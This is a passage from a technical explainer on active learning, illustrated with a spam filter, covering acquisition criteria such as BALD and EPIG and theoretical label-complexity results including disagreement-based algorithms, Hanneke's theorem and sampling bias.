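$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\sum_y P_c(y)\log_2\frac{P_c(y)}{\bar P(y)} = H[\bar P] - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c H[P_c].$$

This is the second form of BALD, with an average over $C$ committee members in place of the average over the posterior. If the members are drawn at random from the posterior, mean divergence estimates BALD and approaches the exact value as the committee grows. Small committees give estimates that are too low on average. Four random draws from the half-and-half posterior give about 0.41 bits on average instead of 0.53, because sometimes three or all four come from the same half.

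BALD needs several answers to identify noise. Suppose the filter has a separate unknown spam rate for one kind of message, with all rates equally probable at the start, and the owner marks exactly half of these messages as spam. The entropy of the next answer stays at 1 bit, while the BALD score starts at 0.28 bits, falls to 0.06 after ten answers and is about 0.01 after fifty. A learner with fifty questions could waste several of them before the score drops below those of other messages. The hypothesis class must also allow for noise. If every hypothesis gives each label a probability of 0 or 1, the noise term is always zero and the BALD score equals the entropy.

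Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary. Entropy and a vote-counting committee performed poorly there, but BALD did not. On the real classification tasks, they counted the labels each method needed to reach 97.5 per cent of the performance obtained from the whole pool. BALD did best overall. Its closest rival, a method that minimises expected loss, needed a median of only 1.4 more labels, but it took far more computing time and, unlike BALD, used the locations of the test inputs. BALD sometimes did badly on its first few queries, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing those at random.

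### When information about parameters is useless

A learner can gain a lot of information about its parameters without predicting any better. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole curves and assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. In the example, the correlation between two points on the curve falls off very quickly with distance. The designer needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner asks for the values at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The ten noisy answers each give half a bit of information about the curve, five bits in total, but practically none about its shape between 0 and 1. As the queries become more numerous and more widely spaced, the BALD score grows without limit while the information about the predictions goes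 to zero.

Similarly, in the inbox, BALD can make the same mistake as uncertainty sampling and choose a message in an unfamiliar language, because the message's label gives real information about the weights of rarely used words. BALD also fails on the eleven messages. If the outlier's label is fixed but unknown, the outlier scores 1 bit and each newsletter scores 0.97, so BALD chooses the outlier.

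A larger pool makes the problem worse because it contains more unusual inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran BALD on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs and found that accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extremes. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them cannot explain the result. Discarding unusual inputs beforehand is not a reliable remedy, because a rare input can share the features that determine the labels of common ones.

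Houlsby and colleagues had already described a partial remedy, in which the designer chooses the parameters of interest, averages over the rest, and measures only the information gained about the chosen ones. This works when particular parameters have a meaning, as in a scientific model, but nobody can say which of a neural network's weights matter for tomorrow's mail.

### Information about predictions

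Bickford Smith and colleagues instead measure information about the predictions themselves. The designer specifies a target distribution, meaning the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is the average mutual information between the label $y$ of the candidate $x$ and the label $y_*$ of a target $x_*$ drawn at random from that distribution:

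$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\,H[y_* \mid x_*, D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[y_* \mid x_*, D, x, y]\,\big].$$

If each of the eleven messages is equally likely to be the target, a newsletter scores 0.88 bits and the outlier 0.09. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) points out that MacKay introduced a version of this measure in 1992, under the name mean marginal information gain, but it attracted little attention. MacKay's version used a fixed set of target inputs and a Gaussian approximation of the posterior.

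The formula can be computed from the current posterior, without the refit that expected error reduction requires for every imagined answer. This is possible because mutual information depends only on the joint probabilities of the two labels. To find each joint probability, the program multiplies the probability of the candidate's label by the probability of the target's label under each hypothesis, then averages the products over the hypotheses.

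Suppose the four filters give a target message the same probabilities as the bookseller's offer, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, in the same order. The average product for "both spam" is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent, and the mutual information is 0.32 bits. If the filters instead give the target 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average product is 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. The filters disagree just as much about the target in both cases, but in the second, an answer about the offer would not help to choose between the filters that disagree about the target, so it would not improve the prediction.

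In classification, maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the model's expected log loss on the targets after the answer. In an exact Bayesian model, EPIG and expected error reduction therefore rank queries identically if they use the log loss and the same targets, but they differ in computation. With $K$ hypotheses drawn from the posterior and $M$ targets, EPIG takes on the order of $MK$ operations per candidate and no refits, while BALD takes on the order of $K$ operations.

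Target inputs are often easy to find. They can be inputs that the designer is not allowed to send for labelling, such as private messages, while the queries come from a different pool. If the designer knows only how common each label will be in use, they can use the model's predictions to reweight the pool to match those frequencies. Otherwise, they can use a random sample from the pool.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD on several problems. On the artificial problem with 100,000 inputs, averaged over 100 runs of up to 50 labels, EPIG dealt well with the large pool that had misled BALD. On telescope, satellite and speech data, with 300 labels and 20 runs, it did better than BALD or equally well, both with random forests and with neural networks. They then used images of handwritten digits in three versions:

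- In the first, all ten digits were equally common in the pool and in the test.
- In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as the digits 0 to 4, but equally common in the test.
- In the third, the test contained only 1s and 7s, so about four fifths of the pool was irrelevant.

EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in all three, and its lead over BALD was widest in the third. It still performed well when its targets came from the pool, which matters because a designer often has no better source for them.

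### Losses, newer models and larger gains

EPIG treats a given amount of log loss as equally bad wherever it occurs, but for the inbox, putting a real message in the spam folder is worse than letting an advertisement through. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) show in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* that every loss defines its own query score. They measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available prediction or action, and score a query by how much its answer is expected to reduce that loss. Log loss on future labels gives EPIG, log loss on parameters gives BALD, and squared error gives a criterion that reduces the variance of the predictions.

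Finding the best action after every possible answer normally takes too much computation. Huang and colleagues identify a broad class of losses, including squared error and log loss, for which the best action is an average over the posterior, so a formula can give it without a search. These losses can also be weighted. In the inbox example, the designer could give real messages a weight of 50 and spam a weight of 1, and the weighted EPIG would then favour queries that help to recognise real mail.

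The weights have a price, as one of their experiments shows. The task was to learn a curve from three initial points and 25 queries, and the weighted loss penalised errors much more where the curve was high:

| Queries chosen by | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.92 | 343 |
| Variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

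The weighted score reduced the weighted loss by a third compared with the unweighted score. But its ordinary squared error was worse than that of random selection, because it undersampled the low parts of the curve. A designer who is unsure of the weights therefore risks more by using them than by leaving them out.

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) applied EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many artificial tables. Such a network predicts the missing labels in a new table from the labelled rows in its input, without further training. To simulate an answer, the program adds one row to the input and runs the network again, which avoids the slow refit in Roy and McCallum's method. Frey scored 64 shortlisted candidates per round against up to 256 targets, and compared ten selection rules on twenty datasets with up to 100 labels.

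By the end, EPIG had the highest average Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance. It scored 0.578, compared with 0.563 for margin sampling and 0.536 for random labels. For roughly the first 60 labels, however, a rule that combined uncertainty with spreading the queries across the input space did better, probably because the early predictions contained too little information to guide the choice.

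Part of EPIG's lead came from its use of the unlabelled test inputs as targets, since margin sampling did not use them. A control that picked test inputs at random and requested labels for their nearest neighbours in the pool reached 0.556, almost half of EPIG's gain over random labels. A similar rule that started from the most uncertain test inputs reached 0.570, which was statistically indistinguishable from EPIG. On the larger datasets it took 18 seconds per run, compared with 145 for EPIG. This simpler rule is a sensible first choice for a designer who already has a sample of target inputs.

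Researchers have also adapted EPIG to other tasks. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it to choose data for estimating how the effect of a treatment varies between people. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, extend it to requesting several labels at once, because taking the highest-scoring queries can sharply reduce performance. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG's usual form for Gaussian processes treats settings such as how quickly the curve varies as known, and does not favor queries that would help to learn them. If the initial settings are wrong, the learner may misjudge which answers will help.

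### Choosing between the criteria

The table compares the criteria for $n$ candidates, $L$ possible labels, $M$ target inputs and $K$ hypotheses drawn from the posterior. The computation estimates do not account for the shortcuts.

| Criterion | What it needs | Cost per query | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | One model's probabilities | $n$ predictions | Noise, and the effect on other inputs |
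| Expected error reduction | A loss, target inputs and a model that updates quickly | $nL$ refits and $nLM$ predictions | Mistakes that the refitted model makes with confidence |
| BALD | Posterior samples | $nK$ predictions | Which inputs the model will face |
| EPIG | Posterior samples and target inputs | About $nMK$ operations | Differences in how costly mistakes are |
| Weighted EPIG | The same, and a weight for each label | About $nMK$ operations | Accuracy on labels with low weights |

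EPIG suits the inbox best, because the owner's recent mail supplies the target inputs. If the filter can be updated as quickly as naive Bayes, expected error reduction with the log loss should choose similar messages without needing posterior samples. BALD suits a scientist who wants to know the parameters for their own sake, or a designer who cannot yet say where the model will be used. In that case, removing obviously irrelevant inputs from the pool first is worthwhile. All of these methods use the model's probabilities, so they also need an initial set of randomly chosen labeled examples.

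They also measure only the benefit of the next question, because finding the best whole set of queries is computationally intractable in general. This often does little harm for BALD, and Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that choosing one query at a time can be nearly optimal. Scores based on predictions can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the single target message is spam exactly when the answers to two other questions match, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Neither answer alone changes the target's probability from 0.5, but together they determine its label. EPIG therefore gives each question a score of zero, while BALD gives each 1 bit.

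## Estimating how many answers can be saved

A good acquisition function picks a useful next question, but it doesn't estimate how many questions the whole task will take. Theorists measure this with label complexity, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a chosen error $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$. The saving is the label complexity of passive learning divided by that of active learning. This ratio ranges from several hundred down to 1, which means no saving, and sometimes differs this much between problems that look almost the same.

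### A threshold on a line

Suppose the owner sorts 1,000 messages by how many links they contain, and every message past some unknown point is spam while none before it is. The point has 1,001 possible positions. The owner can find it by binary search, asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, as in the high-low game. Each answer rules out about half the remaining positions, so ten questions are enough to find the exact one, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

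A random sample narrows the point down only to the gap between the nearest labelled messages on either side. A sample of 500 has a one in four chance of including both messages next to the point. If the owner will accept a filter that is wrong about 1 per cent of the mail, about 370 random labels are enough with 95 per cent confidence, whereas seven are enough if they are chosen. For an error of 0.1 per cent, the figures are about 3,700 and ten. The number of random labels grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted error rate, while the number of chosen labels grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives thresholds as the canonical example of an exponential improvement.

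Binary search reduces only the number of labels needed. It cannot place the threshold more finely than the pool allows, so reaching an error of 0.1 per cent still requires a thousand or more unlabelled messages, from which the learner selects ten to be labelled.

### A burst that may not be there

If the same messages are sorted by arrival time, and any spam came in one unbroken burst, then every possible rule is an interval. Binary search fails because a "not spam" answer about the middle message does not reveal whether the burst came earlier, later or not at all. To be certain of finding a burst of ten messages, the learner has to ask about every tenth message, or 100 in all. For a burst that makes up a share $\epsilon$ of the mail, it needs about $1/\epsilon$ questions, which is the same order as with random labels.

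But once the learner has one spam message from the burst, the start and end of the burst are two ordinary thresholds, and binary search finds each with at most ten questions. An owner who can point to one example therefore saves most of the questions. Lewis and Gale's classifiers had this advantage, because each began with three headlines on its topic.

The $1/\epsilon$ figure is for the worst case, where the burst is as small as the error the owner will accept. A larger burst is much easier to find. The learner can ask about random messages until it hits spam, which takes ten questions on average if the burst is a tenth of the mail, and then search for the burst's two ends. If there is no burst, a default guess of "no spam" is right from the start.

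Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, work out how much this distinction matters for noise-free problems. For intervals, the best error guarantee that covers all bursts at once shrinks only as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions. For any one fixed burst, the error eventually falls exponentially, but how soon depends on the burst. For thresholds, both kinds of guarantee are exponential. For linear classifiers such as the spam filter, the error on a fixed problem can fall faster than $1/n$, but on some problems only slightly faster.

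The learner does not know which burst it faces. If fifty random messages contain no spam, the rule "no spam" may be exactly right, but fifty random questions would also miss a burst of 1 per cent about 60 per cent of the time. The learner may therefore already have a perfect rule and still need hundreds of labels to show that it is perfect.

### Asking only where surviving rules disagree

Cohn and colleagues' 1994 algorithm, now called CAL after its three authors, extends binary search to any hypothesis class. It assumes that the problem is realizable and the answers are noise-free.

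1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Take the next message from the stream.
3. If all the surviving rules give it the same label, record that label without asking.
4. If any two of them disagree, ask the owner, and discard the rules that the answer contradicts.

The labels recorded in step 3 must be correct, because the true rule is always among the surviving rules. *Lecture 14*, from a University of Washington course, illustrates this with straight lines that separate two groups of points. The lines that still fit form a region of disagreement, and the learner can infer the label of any point outside it. The learner therefore ends up with a random sample of correctly labeled messages, although the owner supplied only some of the labels. There is no sampling bias, because the learner skips only the questions whose answers it already knows.

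A program can test whether the surviving rules disagree about a new message without listing the rules. It fits one filter to the answers so far plus the message marked as spam, and another to the same answers plus the message marked as not spam. If both filters fit their data without an error, the survivors disagree. The committee method of Freund and colleagues is less cautious, since it requests a label only when two randomly drawn survivors disagree.

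### The disagreement coefficient

CAL saves many labels if the region of disagreement shrinks quickly as the surviving rules improve. The disagreement coefficient measures this. Let $h^*$ be the true rule, let $B(h^*, r)$ be all the rules that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of the population, and let $\mathrm{DIS}$ of a set of rules be the inputs on which some two of them disagree. The coefficient is

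$$\theta(\epsilon) = \sup_{r > \epsilon} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big)}{r},$$

the largest ratio between the share of inputs in dispute and the radius $r$, for any radius above $\epsilon$.

For a threshold with inputs spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the rules within $r$ of the true threshold $t$ are the thresholds between $t-r$ and $t+r$. They disagree only about inputs in that range, which has length $2r$, so the coefficient is 2.

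Suppose the rules are intervals and the true one is empty, so no mail is spam. The rules within $r$ of it are all the intervals no longer than $r$, wherever they lie. Every input belongs to some of these and not to others, so the whole population is in dispute however small $r$ is. The ratio is $1/r$, and the coefficient is $1/\epsilon$. If the true burst covers a tenth of the mail, the coefficient is only 10, because once $r$ drops below a tenth, every remaining rule overlaps the burst and only messages near its two ends are in dispute.

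The label bound also depends on the size of the class, measured by its VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. A linear classifier with $k$ input features and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of $k+1$.

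Suppose all the surviving rules lie within $r$ of the truth. To halve $r$, the learner needs correct labels on roughly $d/r$ new random messages, leaving out constants and logarithms. The survivors dispute at most a share $\theta r$ of these, so the owner has to label only about $\theta d$ of them. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ halvings, which gives

$$\text{labels} \approx \theta\, d \log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

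For an error rate of one in a thousand, the estimate is about 20 answers for thresholds, twice as many as binary search needs. For the empty interval, the estimate exceeds $1/\epsilon$, so it does not guarantee any saving over passive learning.

Two papers from 2026 use the coefficient. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) concerns learners that choose from a pool instead of constructing their own inputs. It says that a class has "logarithmic disagreement" if $\theta$ grows no faster than $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and for such a class the bound above is still far below $1/\epsilon$. The paper also gives the standard size of a sufficient sample. For linear classifiers through the origin in $n$ dimensions, every rule that fits a correctly labelled random sample will very probably have an error below $\epsilon$ if the size of the sample is of order

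$$\frac{n \log(1/\epsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten dimensions, an error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 4,900 messages, ignoring constants. CAL can infer most of their labels, but it still has to collect the messages.

*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) bounds the coefficient for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features. A tree that tests the same feature twice along one path can isolate an interval, so it can hide a tiny burst as the sorted inbox did. The paper's favourable result therefore applies only to trees that test each feature at most once on any path, and to data laid out in a regular grid. For these, the number of labels grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of data points. Ordinary tree-fitting programs allow repeated tests of a feature along a path, and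 ordinary data do not form a regular grid.

Active learning may still save labels when the coefficient is large. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, point out that only worst-case lower bounds justify the coefficient, so a better algorithm may need far fewer labels on a particular problem. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that a general procedure can convert any passive algorithm into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. This result holds for noise-free problems, any class of finite VC dimension, and every non-trivial target and distribution. It is less useful to a designer with a fixed budget, which may run out before the savings appear.

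### When no rule is perfect

A single wrong answer can make CAL permanently discard the best rule. The first general remedy was the A² (agnostic active) algorithm, which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published in 2006. It keeps a set of candidate rules, asks about random inputs from the region where they disagree, and uses the answers to compute upper and lower confidence limits on each rule's error. It discards a rule only when the rule's lower limit is above another rule's upper limit. The best rule then survives with high probability, whatever the noise. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), A² never converges much more slowly than passive learning, and the disagreement coefficient determines its worst-case rate.

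Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni later made the same idea easier to run. For each new message, their algorithm fits the best filter that calls it spam and the best filter that calls it legitimate. If one filter makes clearly more mistakes on the data so far, the algorithm records the other filter's label without asking.

Both algorithms need more labels in exchange for their safety. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) attributes this to their conservative querying, since they request a label whenever any two plausible rules disagree, however unlikely the pair. More aggressive algorithms use fewer labels in favourable cases, such as linear classifiers with uniformly distributed inputs.

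Every algorithm needs some minimum number of answers. Let $\eta$ be the error of the best rule in the class, and let the target be an error of at most $\eta + \epsilon$. Suppose two filters are both right about 80 per cent of the mail and disagree on the other 20 per cent, where the owner's answers are almost random, matching the better filter 52.5 per cent of the time. The better filter is then wrong about 9.5 per cent of all mail and the other about 10.5 per cent, so $\eta$ is roughly 0.1 and choosing the wrong filter adds an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 to the error.

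Finding the better filter is like finding out which way a slightly bent coin leans. With a bias of 2.5 percentage points, this takes about 1,100 tosses for 95 per cent confidence. Each label for a message on which the filters disagree counts as one toss. An active learner asks only about these messages, so it needs about 1,100 labels. Only one in five of a passive learner's labels is for such a message, so it needs about 5,400.

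The same reasoning gives the general formulas. The disputed mail has a share of about $2\eta$, and the bias is $\epsilon/4\eta$. Detecting a bias takes a number of tosses in proportion to one over its square, so the active learner needs on the order of $\eta^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. The passive learner needs $1/2\eta$ times as many, which is on the order of $\eta/\epsilon^2$. A class of VC dimension $d$ can contain about $d$ separate disputes of this kind, so the worst cases are of order

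$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(active)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\,\eta}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(passive)}.$$

Active learning cannot give exponential savings in general, because for a fixed $\eta$ the number of labels grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for both active and passive learners. The remaining saving is a constant factor of about $1/\eta$.

### Hanneke's theorem

For almost twenty years, nobody knew whether active learning could save even that factor for every class. The bounds for disagreement-based algorithms multiply the active learning figure by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity. With $\eta = 0.1$, a coefficient of 10 cancels the advantage over passive learning.

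*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the extra factor. It proves that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term in the optimal number of queries is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to $\eta$. The passive term is of order $d\eta/\epsilon^2$, so the active one is of order $d\eta^2/\epsilon^2$, which matches the minimum from the two filters.

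The method resembles the way the active learner handled those filters. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) describe it as adaptively isolating regions of high variance while gradually discarding rules that do badly. Their own related algorithm, which learns passively, looks for two rules that both seem nearly optimal but disagree about a large share of inputs, and sets those inputs aside.

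This seems to help because nearly optimal rules rarely disagree when $\eta$ is small. Whenever two rules disagree about a message, one of them is wrong, so the share of messages they disagree on is at most the sum of their error rates. For two nearly optimal rules, that sum is only a little over $2\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, the troublesome region is therefore small too, and an active learner can concentrate its questions there. On the rest of the mail, the remaining good rules are close together, and telling them apart takes fewer labels.

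For $d = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the leading terms are 1,000 labels for active learning and 10,000 for passive learning, again leaving out constants. The totals also include lower-order terms. If $\eta$ is zero, the leading term disappears, but finding a tiny burst in noise-free mail still takes about $1/\epsilon$ questions. Five separate bursts, each confined to its own stretch of time, form a class of VC dimension 10 that needs on the order of $10/\epsilon$ questions, so the lower-order terms for such a class must add up to at least that much.

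At $\epsilon = 0.01$, this second term is 1,000, as large as the first. Passive learning has a term of the same order, so the rough totals for this hard class are as follows.

| $\epsilon$ | Passive: $d\eta/\epsilon^2 + d/\epsilon$ | Active: $d\eta^2/\epsilon^2 + d/\epsilon$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 240 | 2.5 times |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 5.5 times |
| 0.001 | 1,010,000 | 110,000 | 9.2 times |

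The full factor of $1/\eta$ appears only when $\epsilon$ is well below $\eta^2$. Few spam filter designers need to reduce the error from 11 per cent to 10.1 per cent, and fewer could pay for 110,000 labels. At the accuracy they are likely to want, the theorem allows a saving smaller than $1/\eta$. Savings can be larger than the table shows for classes without hidden bursts, such as thresholds.

### Fixed labels and a class that is too simple

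A filter's best error can be nonzero because the owner answers inconsistently, or because the owner's answers follow a fixed pattern that is too complicated for the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case, where every input has one fixed label but no rule in the class gets every label right.

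Suppose the class has two filters, which disagree about at most $K$ messages. An active learner can get the right label for each of these messages by asking about all $K$, however small $\epsilon$ is. A passive learner needs on the order of $K^{1/3}/\epsilon$ labels, because it has to wait for the disputed messages to turn up. With $K = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the active learner asks 100 questions, while the passive learner needs roughly 4,600 random labels. Ben-David and colleagues leave the question of active learning with larger classes open.

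Fixed labels help much less when two rules can disagree about an unlimited number of inputs, as they can in most practical classes. The passive bound then returns to its classical order of $1/\epsilon^2$. For the learner, a long run of different messages whose labels follow no pattern that a rule in the class can capture is much like a run of coin tosses. If the owner gives the same answers when asked again, a richer class of rules may reduce the error, and by the formulas above a smaller $\eta$ also increases the saving.

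### Milder noise

The two filters were hard to tell apart because the disputed answers were close to even odds. Theorists have studied what happens when inputs with near-even odds are absent or rare.

The Massart condition excludes them. It requires the probability of each label to differ from one half by at least some fixed $\gamma$, and the rule that always picks the more probable label to belong to the class. Suppose every answer about the messages sorted by links is independently right 70 per cent of the time, so that $\gamma$ is 0.2. If the learner puts each question to 67 people and takes the majority answer, all ten steps of the binary search will be right with 95 per cent confidence. The total is 670 labels, and halving the error takes only about another 67. The saving is still exponential, although each step needs more labels. Asking the same owner 67 times would not work, since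 people tend to repeat their mistakes.

The Tsybakov condition allows inputs whose labels are close to even odds but limits how common they are. The share of inputs whose label probability lies within $t$ of one half must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and higher values mean less noise. Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved that the optimal number of labels for randomly drawn inputs is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^{2-\alpha}$, which closed a twenty-year-old gap between the upper and lower bounds.

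The number of labels an active learner needs is easy to estimate for a threshold. Let the inputs be uniform, and let the probability of spam be $0.5 + x$ at a distance $x$ past the threshold and $0.5 - x$ at a distance $x$ before it. This gives $\alpha = 1/2$. Misplacing the threshold by $x$ adds $x^2$ to the error, so for an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 the learner can be off by 0.1. At that distance, the probability of spam differs from 0.5 by 0.1, and detecting this difference takes on the order of 100 labels. A passive learner gets only about one label in ten from that range, so it needs on the order of 1,000. For an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, the active learner needs on the order of 10,000 labels and the passive learner 1,000,000. The saving keeps growing as the target gets stricter, unlike the fixed factor of $1/\eta$, but both numbers grow as powers of $1/\epsilon$, so the improvement is no longer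 exponential.

This pattern of noise is natural for a question of degree. People agree about obvious spam and obvious letters from friends, but their answers become gradually less predictable in between. A designer should therefore not plan on exponential savings for such questions unless the filter is allowed to leave the middle cases undecided.

### Permission to abstain

In most of these lower bounds, the learner uses its labels on inputs where even the best guess is wrong nearly half the time. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the classifier decline to answer instead, with a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. The learner then needs exponentially fewer labels than in passive learning, or in active learning where the classifier must always answer.

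Zhu explains the gain with a problem that has only one kind of input. Suppose all messages share the same unknown probability of being spam, and the filter may put them in an "undecided" folder, where each counts as 0.4 errors. If the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, any fixed guess is wrong at least 40 per cent of the time, so using the folder is no worse than guessing. The learner needs to tell whether the probability is above or below one half only when it is outside that range, and 600 labels are enough to do this with 95 per cent confidence.

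That number does not depend on $\epsilon$. A filter that has to guess needs up to about 60,000 labels to be sure of coming within 0.01 of the best guess, and 6 million to come within 0.001. All these figures come from a standard bound on averages, so they overstate what a learner would need in practice, though about equally.

The algorithm abstains only where the answers are close to even odds, a property the 2022 paper calls proper abstention. This stops a learner from abstaining on difficult but answerable questions. It also prevents noise-seeking, where a learner keeps asking about inputs whose answers are random. Zhu adds that, with adjustments, the same classifier needs the optimal number of labels under Massart or Tsybakov noise when it is judged by its ordinary error.

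Whether the undecided folder saves work depends on how much effort its messages take to handle. If the owner reads them anyway, counting each one as 0.4 errors may be reasonable. If a person has to spend five minutes on each, the designer has moved the work from training to daily use, where it continues indefinitely. The main guarantee also assumes that the model class contains the true label probabilities, which is a stronger assumption than A² makes. The 2022 paper includes an extension for misspecified classes.

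### Why the best strategy is hard to find

Bounds in terms of $\theta$ or $d$ describe a whole class of problems, but a designer would prefer a program that finds the shortest series of questions for the actual pool and rules. Price and Zhou's algorithm comes close to this in one sense. For any class of rules and any distribution of inputs, if some strategy can reach an error of order $\eta$ with $m$ questions, their algorithm reaches an error of that order with on the order of $m \log |H|$ questions, where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class. With 1,000 rules, the base-two logarithm is about 10.

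They also proved that improving on the logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm can do it on every problem unless P equals NP. For example, suppose one rule calls nothing spam, and each of the others calls some set of messages spam. To confirm the first rule, the learner has to ask about at least one message from each of those sets. Finding the fewest messages that achieve this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate to within much less than a logarithmic factor.

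This partly justifies methods that choose one question at a time. However, Price and Zhou's algorithm only guarantees an error of order $\eta$, which may mean several times $\eta$. If the best filter is wrong about 10 per cent of the mail, a guarantee of 30 per cent is of little use. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* has a tighter target of the same kind, an error of at most $(1+\epsilon)\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 11 per cent.

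### Using the bounds to plan

The bounds poorly predict the number of labels because they leave out constants or include very large ones. The committee guarantee, for example, requires 3,700 labels for an error of 1 per cent in its idealised problem. The ratio between the active and passive figures is more informative, because some of the same slack appears in both.

The ratio to remember is $1/\eta$. Hanneke's theorem covers every class and the best possible algorithm, while Mussmann and Liang derived a formula of the same form for uncertainty sampling by a different method, so the agreement makes the rule more credible. Active learning is worth considerable effort if the best filter will misclassify 1 per cent of the mail, but much less if it will misclassify a quarter.

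The designer does not know $\eta$ in advance but can estimate it roughly from a first batch of random labels. If error on fresh random labels has stopped falling at 25 per cent, either the answers are noisy or the hypothesis class is too simple, and better-chosen questions will help less than clearer instructions to the annotators or a better model. The same batch may reveal a hidden burst. If the label of interest is so rare that 200 random messages contain none, finding the first example will take up most of the budget, and searching by keyword or asking the owner for an example is likely to find one sooner than any acquisition function.

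Another mistake is to apply one algorithm's guarantee to a different algorithm. The guarantees for CAL and A² depend on requesting a label for every message on which plausible rules disagree. The query loop in most software requests labels for the messages nearest the current threshold and treats the rest as settled. None of these theorems applies to that loop, and it can converge to the wrong rule on a problem where A² would not.

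Even if training needs few labels, testing may need many more. Seven questions locate a noise-free threshold to within 1 per cent, and that is enough if the owner is sure that the rule is a threshold. Otherwise, the owner needs a test that does not assume this. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the filter's error is below 1 per cent requires about 300 random messages, all classified correctly.

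## How chosen questions distort what is learned

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which the data lie in four groups along a line and the learner can only choose a threshold. If the learner queries the points nearest its current threshold, it settles on the wrong threshold, and further labels do not help.

Suppose a program scores each message in the inbox from 0 to 100 for how much it looks like an advertisement, and the filter treats everything above the cut-off as spam. The order, shares and labels of the groups below come from Dasgupta and Hsu. The scores and kinds of mail are only illustrations.

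| Mail | Score | Share | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letters | 0–20 | 45% | Not spam |
| Scams written like letters | 22–24 | 5% | Spam |
| Newsletters | 40–60 | 5% | Not spam below 50, spam above |
| Advertisements | 80–100 | 45% | Spam |

The best cut-off is 21. It misclassifies only the newsletters below 50, which make up 2.5 per cent of the mail. A cut-off of 50 gets every newsletter right but lets all the scams through, so its error is 5 per cent.

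### Why the learner never asks about the scams

Suppose the learner picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the labels so far, or the middle of the range if several tie. It starts with ten random messages, which include no scams about 60 per cent of the time. Say they are all letters and advertisements, with the highest letter at 19 and the lowest advertisement at 81.

1. The cut-off starts at 50, halfway between 19 and 81, so the learner asks about a newsletter that scores about 50.
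2. If the owner marks it as spam, the cut-off drops to about 35. The nearest message is then a newsletter at 40, because the closest scam, at 24, is about twice as far away. The owner marks that newsletter as legitimate, and the cut-off moves back up to 45.
3. If the owner marks the newsletter at 50 as legitimate instead, the cut-off rises to about 65. The nearest message is a newsletter at 60, which is spam, and the cut-off moves back down to 55.
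4. In both cases, each further answer narrows the range around 50, and every further query is a newsletter.

The learner ends up with an error of 5 per cent, although a cut-off of 21 would have given 2.5 per cent. It cannot detect the mistake from its own labels, because after forty queries its cut-off of 50 classifies all fifty labelled messages correctly, while the cut-off of 21 misclassifies roughly twenty of them.

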